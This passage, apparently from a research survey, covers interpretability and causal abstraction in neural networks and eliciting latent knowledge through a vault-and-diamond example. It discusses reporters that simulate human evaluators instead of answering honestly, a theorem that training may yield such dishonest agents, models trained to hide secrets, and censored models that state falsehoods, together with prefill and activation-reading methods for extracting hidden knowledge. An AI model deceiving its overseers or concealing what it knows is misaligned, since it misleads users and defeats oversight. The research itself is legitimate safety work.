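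The median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons grew with the size of the network, from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that large models trained on many tasks are less ambiguous, but nobody can list all the explanations of a large model to check.

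Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is to predict or control the network, since any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions is enough. Uniqueness matters more if the goal is to learn what the network represents, because the competing explanations differ on that.

In larger networks, researchers more often have the opposite problem, that no interesting candidate fits well. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and used DAS to look for each possible partial sum in each layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, each partial sum fitted only some of the interventions. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably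 because the model processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second.

One candidate causal model had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in every layer, but its only intermediate variable was the total, so it represents only the fact that the answer depends on the input. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between a hypothesis's IIA and its strength, measured by the number of inputs it explains. They combined several candidates, assigned each input to the one that fitted it best, and left some inputs unexplained. The higher the accuracy they required, the fewer inputs the combination could explain.

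### How well the variables can be located

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares methods for locating variables in language models. Each task comes with a candidate causal model and fixed pairs of inputs. In two-digit addition, for example, the variable is whether the units carry a one. The base question might be 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source question 30 + 47, which doesn't. If a method has located the carry, replacing its value in the base question with its value from the source question should make the language model answer 32 instead of 42.

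The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B at each method's best layer. The "neurons" and "SAE features" methods learn which neurons or features to swap, and "everything" swaps all the activations at one position in the text.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the right answer (simple questions) | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
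| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS does best in every row, unsurprisingly, since it is the only method that uses the candidate model to build its directions. SAE features do worse than plain neurons, even though SAEs are meant to separate concepts. Methods that learn graphs over SAE features may therefore be using poor variables.

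For the carry variable, the result for Llama is weak, and no method did better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry, or may encode it nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests that it would be hard to distinguish these explanations by trying increasingly flexible maps.

MIB also tests variables one at a time and does not test the causal relations between facts. A city's country determines its continent, so a language model that represented this relation might change its answer about the continent when the country is edited. MIB counts this change as an error because its candidate causal model treats country, continent and language as separate. The scores are therefore evidence that language models use certain variables, but they provide little evidence about whether the models represent causal relations between those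 variables.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If an explanation correctly describes what a network does, it should help predict when the network will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the network must determine whether a price lies between two bounds. The proposed causal model checks the price against each bound and then combines the results.

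To predict whether the network's answer to a new question is correct, their best method takes the activations that encode a variable, such as the result of one check, and inserts them into runs on other questions that the network is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as the proposed causal model predicts, the network has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts that its answer is correct. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

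The swapping method was compared with a probe on the last word of the question, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and the swapping method 0.907. When the questions used a different currency format, the probe fell to 0.627, while the swapping method still scored 0.856. Across ten such changes, covering all five tasks, the swapping method was best on eight and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

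This is better evidence for the candidate models than a high IIA alone, because a map that merely exploited quirks of the inputs used to fit it would be unlikely to predict mistakes on different ones. Huang and colleagues also found that variables with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions on familiar inputs, but this no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted poorly whether the answer was right, probably because the network computes them correctly even when it makes a mistake later.

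The method depends on having a good candidate causal model. For MMLU, an exam with questions on subjects from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues had only a very incomplete one. On familiar MMLU questions, the language model's confidence was a slightly better guide than the method (0.810 against 0.785).

### How much an accuracy score proves

IIA is an average over a sample of interventions, so it has a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides guaranteed bounds. The simplest says that after n interventions, the measured accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

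$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. With 1,000 interventions and 95% confidence, that is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.90 could mean anything from about 0.86 to 0.94.

This bound is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Researchers often watch the score and stop when it looks good, which biases the result. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A version that narrows faster when the scores vary little needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions in the experiments. A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the average gives them correspondingly less weight.

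The bounds apply only to a stated distribution of interventions, and the choice of distribution can decide the result. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits, removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer, and tested whether the smaller network was a faithful model of the original. When each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 interventions were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

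In the vault, this choice could hide the failure the owner is looking for. Suppose she draws base and source videos at their natural frequencies and tests a subspace that supposedly encodes T but has no effect on the output. The swap should change the image only if the diamond is missing from the base video (10%) and the two videos differ in T (18%). So the useless subspace gives the right output 98.2% of the time, and with enough interventions its IIA could be certified as above 98%. If she instead chose videos in which D and T were each 0 or 1 equally often, the same subspace would score 75%.

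Asiaee's method doesn't determine which explanation is right. It would give the same certificate to all 159 perfect matches in the XOR network, even though they place the intermediate steps in different neurons or differ in what those steps are.

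## Using a recovered model to ask what the network knows

Suppose a candidate model has passed tests like these, and the vault's owner has good evidence that the predictor uses the graph D → C ← T. She still needs to know whether a given plan will leave the diamond in the vault. She could calculate this from the graph or train a second system to answer on the predictor's behalf. Most of the theory concerns the second option, but its main difficulty also arises in the first.

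### Translating or imitating

Christiano and colleagues, writing for the Alignment Research Center, called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They add a *reporter* to the predictor, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. People can label training examples only when they are confident of the answer, so the concern is how the reporter behaves on examples they can't label.

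In their main test case, the predictor and the human each have a causal model. The predictor fixes the nodes for the video so far and the planned actions, works out probabilities for all the other nodes, and reads off the predicted video. The human starts from the actions and the whole video, and reasons with a different set of nodes. A reporter can then get its answers in two ways:

- A *direct translator* computes each node of the human's model from nodes of the predictor's model. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's node to "in the vault" or "gone".
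- A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

We can quantify the difference by comparing two plans. Under plan A, as before, the diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.9 and somebody tampers with the camera with probability 0.1. Under plan B, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. D and T are independent under each plan, and we assume that the predictor infers both correctly. The table shows each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond there?"

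| Diamond | Tampering | Image | Direct translator | Human simulator | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Diamond | Yes | Yes | 81% | 1% |
| Yes | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | 9% | 9% |
| No | No | Empty | No | No | 9% | 9% |
| No | Yes | Diamond | No | Yes | 1% | 81% |

If the training labels cover only the first three rows, both reporters get a perfect score, and gradient descent could find either. If the owner also labels cases from the last row, she will write "yes" because she doesn't know about the tampering, and the human simulator will score better than the translator. The two reporters disagree in 1% of cases under plan A and in 81% under plan B. A reporter could therefore score well on ordinary plans and fail on the plans that a search for good-looking images tends to find.

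Christiano and colleagues tried to rule out the wrong reporters with better data. For example, a person could tamper with the camera in ways that other people would miss, and then label the result. This rules out a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, but not one that makes the best possible use of human concepts. That reporter goes wrong only when the tampering relies on something people don't understand, so nobody can label those cases.

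They also looked for penalties that would favour the translator. Penalising complexity could count against the human simulator, which has to contain a model of a person, but this becomes less effective as the predictor's model grows, because the translator's dictionary gets longer while the model of the person stays the same size. Penalising reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's computation could also help, because the translator needs information about the diamond and the simulator needs the finished image. This can fail if a robber first rigs the camera so that nobody will notice anything and then decides whether to steal, because the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond will be stolen.

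Many reporters with the same training score behave differently outside the training data, so Christiano and colleagues think a solution has to use information beyond the reporter's behaviour. A causal model recovered from the predictor would provide such information.

### Querying the graph

With the graph in hand, the owner can do without a reporter. If the predicted image shows a diamond, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the diamond is really there:

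$$P(D=1 \mid C=1) = \frac{P(D=1)}{1 - P(D=0)\,P(T=0)}.$$

The denominator is the chance of seeing a diamond, which is 0.91 under both plans (1 − 0.1 × 0.9 for plan A and 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 for plan B). A model without the tampering variable has only D → C, with C = D, so in that model seeing a diamond guarantees that there is one.

| Query | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the image show a diamond? | 91% | 91% |
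| If it does, is the diamond there? (model without T) | 100% | 100% |
| If it does, is the diamond there? (model with T) | 98.9% | 11.0% |
| If it does, has somebody tampered with the camera? | 11.0% | 98.9% |
| Would the image show a diamond under do(T=0)? | 90% | 10% |

Only the model with T gives the owner a reason to reject plan B. The last row shows this without mentioning the diamond's location, since plan B's good-looking image would probably disappear if the camera were tamper-proof.

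A model that treats tampering as random camera error would give the wrong answer for plan B. Take a model with D → C in which the camera shows a diamond in 10% of cases where there is none. If P(D=1) is 0.9, this model predicts a 91% chance of a good image and a 98.9% chance that the diamond is there when the image is good. The 98.9% is right for plan A. Plan B has the same 91% chance of a good image, so the model would again fit with P(D=1) = 0.9 and give 98.9%, but the right answer is 11%.

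### What the graph has to supply

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a predictor, a representation and a causal model, and warns against assuming that somebody has already specified the right variables. The calculation above assumed exactly that, and more. Before the owner can query a recovered graph, she needs:

- variables that match her own concepts, so that she knows which node is "the diamond is in the vault";
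- mechanisms as well as arrows;
- the values or probabilities that the predictor currently assigns, for this plan and this video;
- evidence that the predictor relies on the graph.

The mechanisms can change the answer a lot. Suppose thieves usually fake the feed after taking the diamond, so the graph also contains D → T. Tampering follows 90% of thefts and is rare enough otherwise that its overall probability is still 10%. Then an image with a diamond hides an empty vault in 0.09/0.99 = 9.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% when D and T are independent. The owner can tell from the arrow D → T that the two are related, but she can't calculate the 9.1% without knowing how often tampering follows theft.

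Graph learners vary in how well they meet these needs. None of them names hidden variables, and some, such as AVICI, also return no mechanisms. A graph learned from thousands of videos describes them on average, so the owner also needs a probe or similar tool to read the values for one plan. If the owner used the average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, plan B would look like plan A. To get evidence that the predictor relies on the graph, the owner has to intervene inside the network.

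### Variables without names

In the vault example, suppose a perfect method recovers the graph Z₁ → C ← Z₂ with C = max(Z₁, Z₂), and finds that Z₁ = 1 with probability 0.9 and Z₂ = 1 with probability 0.1. This is plan A if Z₁ is the diamond and plan B if Z₁ is the tampering. The arrows, mechanism and probabilities are the same in both cases, so even if the owner knew everything else about the predictor's model, she couldn't tell whether her diamond is safe without knowing what Z₁ and Z₂ stand for.

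*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a way to translate between two models of the world using only their structure and ignoring the labels on their states. This method has the same problem, because it gives two equally good translations for a symmetrical system like the vault.

The owner can break this symmetry by experiment. If she takes the diamond out while the camera is working, the variable for D should change and the one for T should not. She can also fake the feed while the diamond is locked in her desk. These labelled cases identify which variable is D and which is T for the kinds of tampering she can stage, but the predictor may represent a more exotic attack with some other variable.

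The predictor may also have no single variable for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right correspondence *ontology identification*. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's internal quantities don't resemble any concept a person would recognise, than about a predictor that models atoms instead of objects.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a match between concepts is guaranteed. Suppose two agents agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must make the observations independent once its value is known (*mediation*). The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whichever variable the second agent uses, if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the first agent's variable on their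 own (*redundancy*). The "only if" part holds because X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, so the second agent could be using either one as its hidden variable, and the first agent's variable must therefore be a function of each.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. One can measure it in either of two separate regions, and it accounts for everything the regions have in common. In the vault example, X₁ and X₂ could be the images from two cameras that the same tampering would fake. D alone fails mediation, because in an empty vault the two images are either both fake or both genuine. The pair (D, T) satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because a picture of a diamond is compatible with three of the four combinations. C, which is what the images show, meets both conditions. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the owner and the predictor will share C, which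 can mislead her. D and T may still be translatable, but she would have to find the translation by other means.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describe Abram Demski's proposal to test a reporter's translation by intervening on the predictor's state. The researcher makes the smallest change to that state that flips the reporter's answer to one question, reruns the later computation, and checks whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. For example, if the reporter now says the diamond is gone, it should also say that a working camera would show an empty pedestal. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that normally imitates a person but checks one part of the computation for signs of editing. When it detects an edit, it treats the edit as a coded description of a hypothetical case and answers as a person thinking about that case would.

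An interchange intervention would be harder to cheat in this way because it checks the predictor's own image instead of the reporter's answers. But it still requires labelled source videos and an alignment map that is too simple to do the reasoning itself.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues turned the problem of choosing between the two reporters into a theorem. It uses their definition of honesty from the opening section. In symbols, if the agent's own model is Mᴬ and it observes *o*, an honest answer y to a question about a variable Y satisfies

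$$P_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o) \geq P_{M^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}.$$

Given plan B and an image that shows a diamond, an agent with the correct model puts the chance that the diamond is there at 11%, so its honest answer is "no".

An agent, in their sense, is a rule that gives a policy for every *distributional shift*. A distributional shift is a change in how some variables behave, such as tampering becoming common. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of shifts if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under each shift. A training strategy consists of a learning algorithm, a way of collecting data, and a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe. The strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, given what the developers know, it could produce either.

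The theorem assumes that the agent earns its reward by matching an evaluator's best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but does under some other condition. If the strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, then it may produce an *evaluation simulator* (their broader term for a human simulator) instead of an honest agent. The proof has four steps:

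1. Define two rewards. The first pays for giving the most probable value of Y according to the true model. The second pays for agreeing with the evaluator.
2. In training, the evaluator's guess is always the most probable value, so the same policies are best for both rewards.
3. Take an agent that has the correct model of the world and is optimal for the second reward under *every* condition. In training it is also optimal for the first, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.
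4. Under the condition where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer. It has the correct model, so it is being dishonest and not just mistaken.

If nobody tampers with the vault's camera during training, "Is the diamond there?" and "Does the image show a diamond?" always have the same answer, so no number of such examples can teach the agent which question it should answer.

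A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If agents can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because honesty would reduce its reward. This result relies on the assumptions of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

The main theorem of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rules out only certainty, a weaker result than the title suggests. It doesn't establish how often training will produce an evaluation simulator, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' strategy is indifferent. Real training is biased towards some solutions. If developers knew that these biases favoured honest agents, their strategy would not be indifferent, but nobody has shown that the biases do favour honest agents.

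The theorem also covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour, so it does not apply to reading T from the predictor's activations. Friedl and colleagues say developers usually lack precise access to a system's beliefs, and they list feedback from interpretability methods as future work. However, the same ambiguity can return when the owner decides which activations stand for D. If she picks the ones that best fit her labels, activations that encode what a viewer will believe fit as well as those that encode the diamond.

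The theorem assumes that the developers and the agent share the same variables, which sets the naming problem aside. It also covers only questions about the values of variables, such as whether T = 1, not questions about causal structure, such as whether T affects C.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to break the tie by telling the model how good the oversight was for each training example, then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its prize results and objected that the model may only learn what kind of evaluator produces each label. Since no training label came from the ideal evaluator, the model's behaviour when asked for an answer that evaluator would accept could be anything.

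### Models trained to keep a secret

The vault is hypothetical, but researchers can build language models that withhold a specific piece of information they have learned. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints.

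They compared black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, with two methods that read its activations. The *logit lens* applies the model's final word-prediction step to an earlier layer, which shows the words the model would predict from that layer. The other finds the most active SAE features. The table gives the share of the models for which each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

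| Method | Access | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the word | Black-box | 0% |
| Trick questions | Black-box | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before any hints | Black-box | 15% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of the game | Black-box | 70% |
| Having another language model guess from the hints | Black-box | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess | Internal | 35% |
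| SAE features, one guess | Internal | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Internal | 75% |
| SAE features, five guesses | Internal | 55% |

The best method is simply to play the game, but Cywiński and colleagues don't expect this to work for a model with a hidden objective. They describe a single-word secret as a relatively simple form of hidden knowledge.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two harder kinds of secret. One is the user's gender, which a model denies knowing. The other is an encoded instruction in the prompt, which a second model follows without revealing what it says. When an auditor asked directly, starting the model's answer with words like "My secret is" succeeded more than 90% of the time for both models. Internal methods helped less. On Taboo, nearly every method failed when the auditor asked directly.

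Part of the reason is that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it. The same may be true of other networks, so an overseer who wants to read T should look while the predictor is doing something that requires T.

The results also depend on how the researchers train the secret into a model. In an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations, which made internal methods look unrealistically effective on Taboo. The 20 models in the table learned only from the game, so their internal scores may be too high for the same reason.

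Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something much closer to a reporter by training language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The roughly one million training examples consisted of questions about the model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about the text it was reading, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the training activations came from secret-keeping models. The oracle still found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

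Later tests are more favourable to internal methods. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports average scores on secret words of 0.79 for an activation oracle, 0.73 for a training-free agent that looks up similar activations in a stored collection, and 0.51 for SAE features. The oracle's higher score may come from the choice of activations, since Karvonen and colleagues found that using a single position in the text worked better for Taboo than using the whole sequence. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that fine-tuning an oracle can leave it with blind spots for the concepts it should reveal. If an overseer gets no report of tampering, the predictor may still represent it.

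Secrets that arise in ordinary development are a fairer test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies two Chinese Qwen3 models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often state falsehoods about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information. On 90 questions, three methods increased truthful answers the most: having the model continue plain text instead of a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated subjects. No method removed all the false answers. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were about as accurate and needed less compute.

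In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the answer and what to ask. A secret word is one value of one variable, so finding it is like finding T for a single video. It doesn't show how T affects C or what the image would show under do(T=0). The secrets also already exist in language, and many of the successful methods work by getting a model to say something it could easily say. The vault's predictor outputs only images, so its owner can't start a sentence and let it finish. The predictor also has no output for T, which is different from concealing it.

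### When a representation is not a belief

Even a correctly decoded variable may not represent the predictor's own estimate of what is true. Suppose a guard watches the camera feed, and the predictor has to forecast whether he will raise the alarm. The predictor may then track a variable G, which represents what the guard believes about the diamond. The guard trusts the image, so G equals D as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

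A probe for D that the owner trains on honest feeds could read G instead. Testing whether the predictor uses the variable wouldn't necessarily expose the error, because G also affects the predicted video. For example, the guard runs in if he thinks the diamond is gone. A predictor of a busy building might contain many such variables, representing what guards, thieves and later viewers of the recording believe. Some would match the truth in almost every case the owner can label.

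Christiano and colleagues list several signs that together would be strong evidence that a network knows a fact, though they don't define knowledge. Some feature of the network's computation should be robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation should explain why the network predicts well, both in general and on the input in question. G fails this test as a representation of the diamond because it stops tracking D when somebody fakes the feed. But the owner can discover this only from faked feeds for which she knows where the diamond was.

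Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what a belief is. On representational accounts, it is an internal state with a certain content, while on dispositional accounts it is a pattern of behavior. Friedl and colleagues take no side and model an AI system's beliefs as a causal model. Some critics think that talk of belief in AI systems risks anthropomorphism on either account.

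Conversely, a graph can imply things that the network never computes. The predictor may use T to forecast images without calculating what they would show if tampering were impossible. When the owner calculates P(C=1 | do(T=0)) from the graph, she learns what follows from the predictor's model, though she may reasonably hesitate to call that one of its beliefs. She can judge a plan without settling that question, as long as she has a variable that still tracks the diamond when the camera shows a false image.
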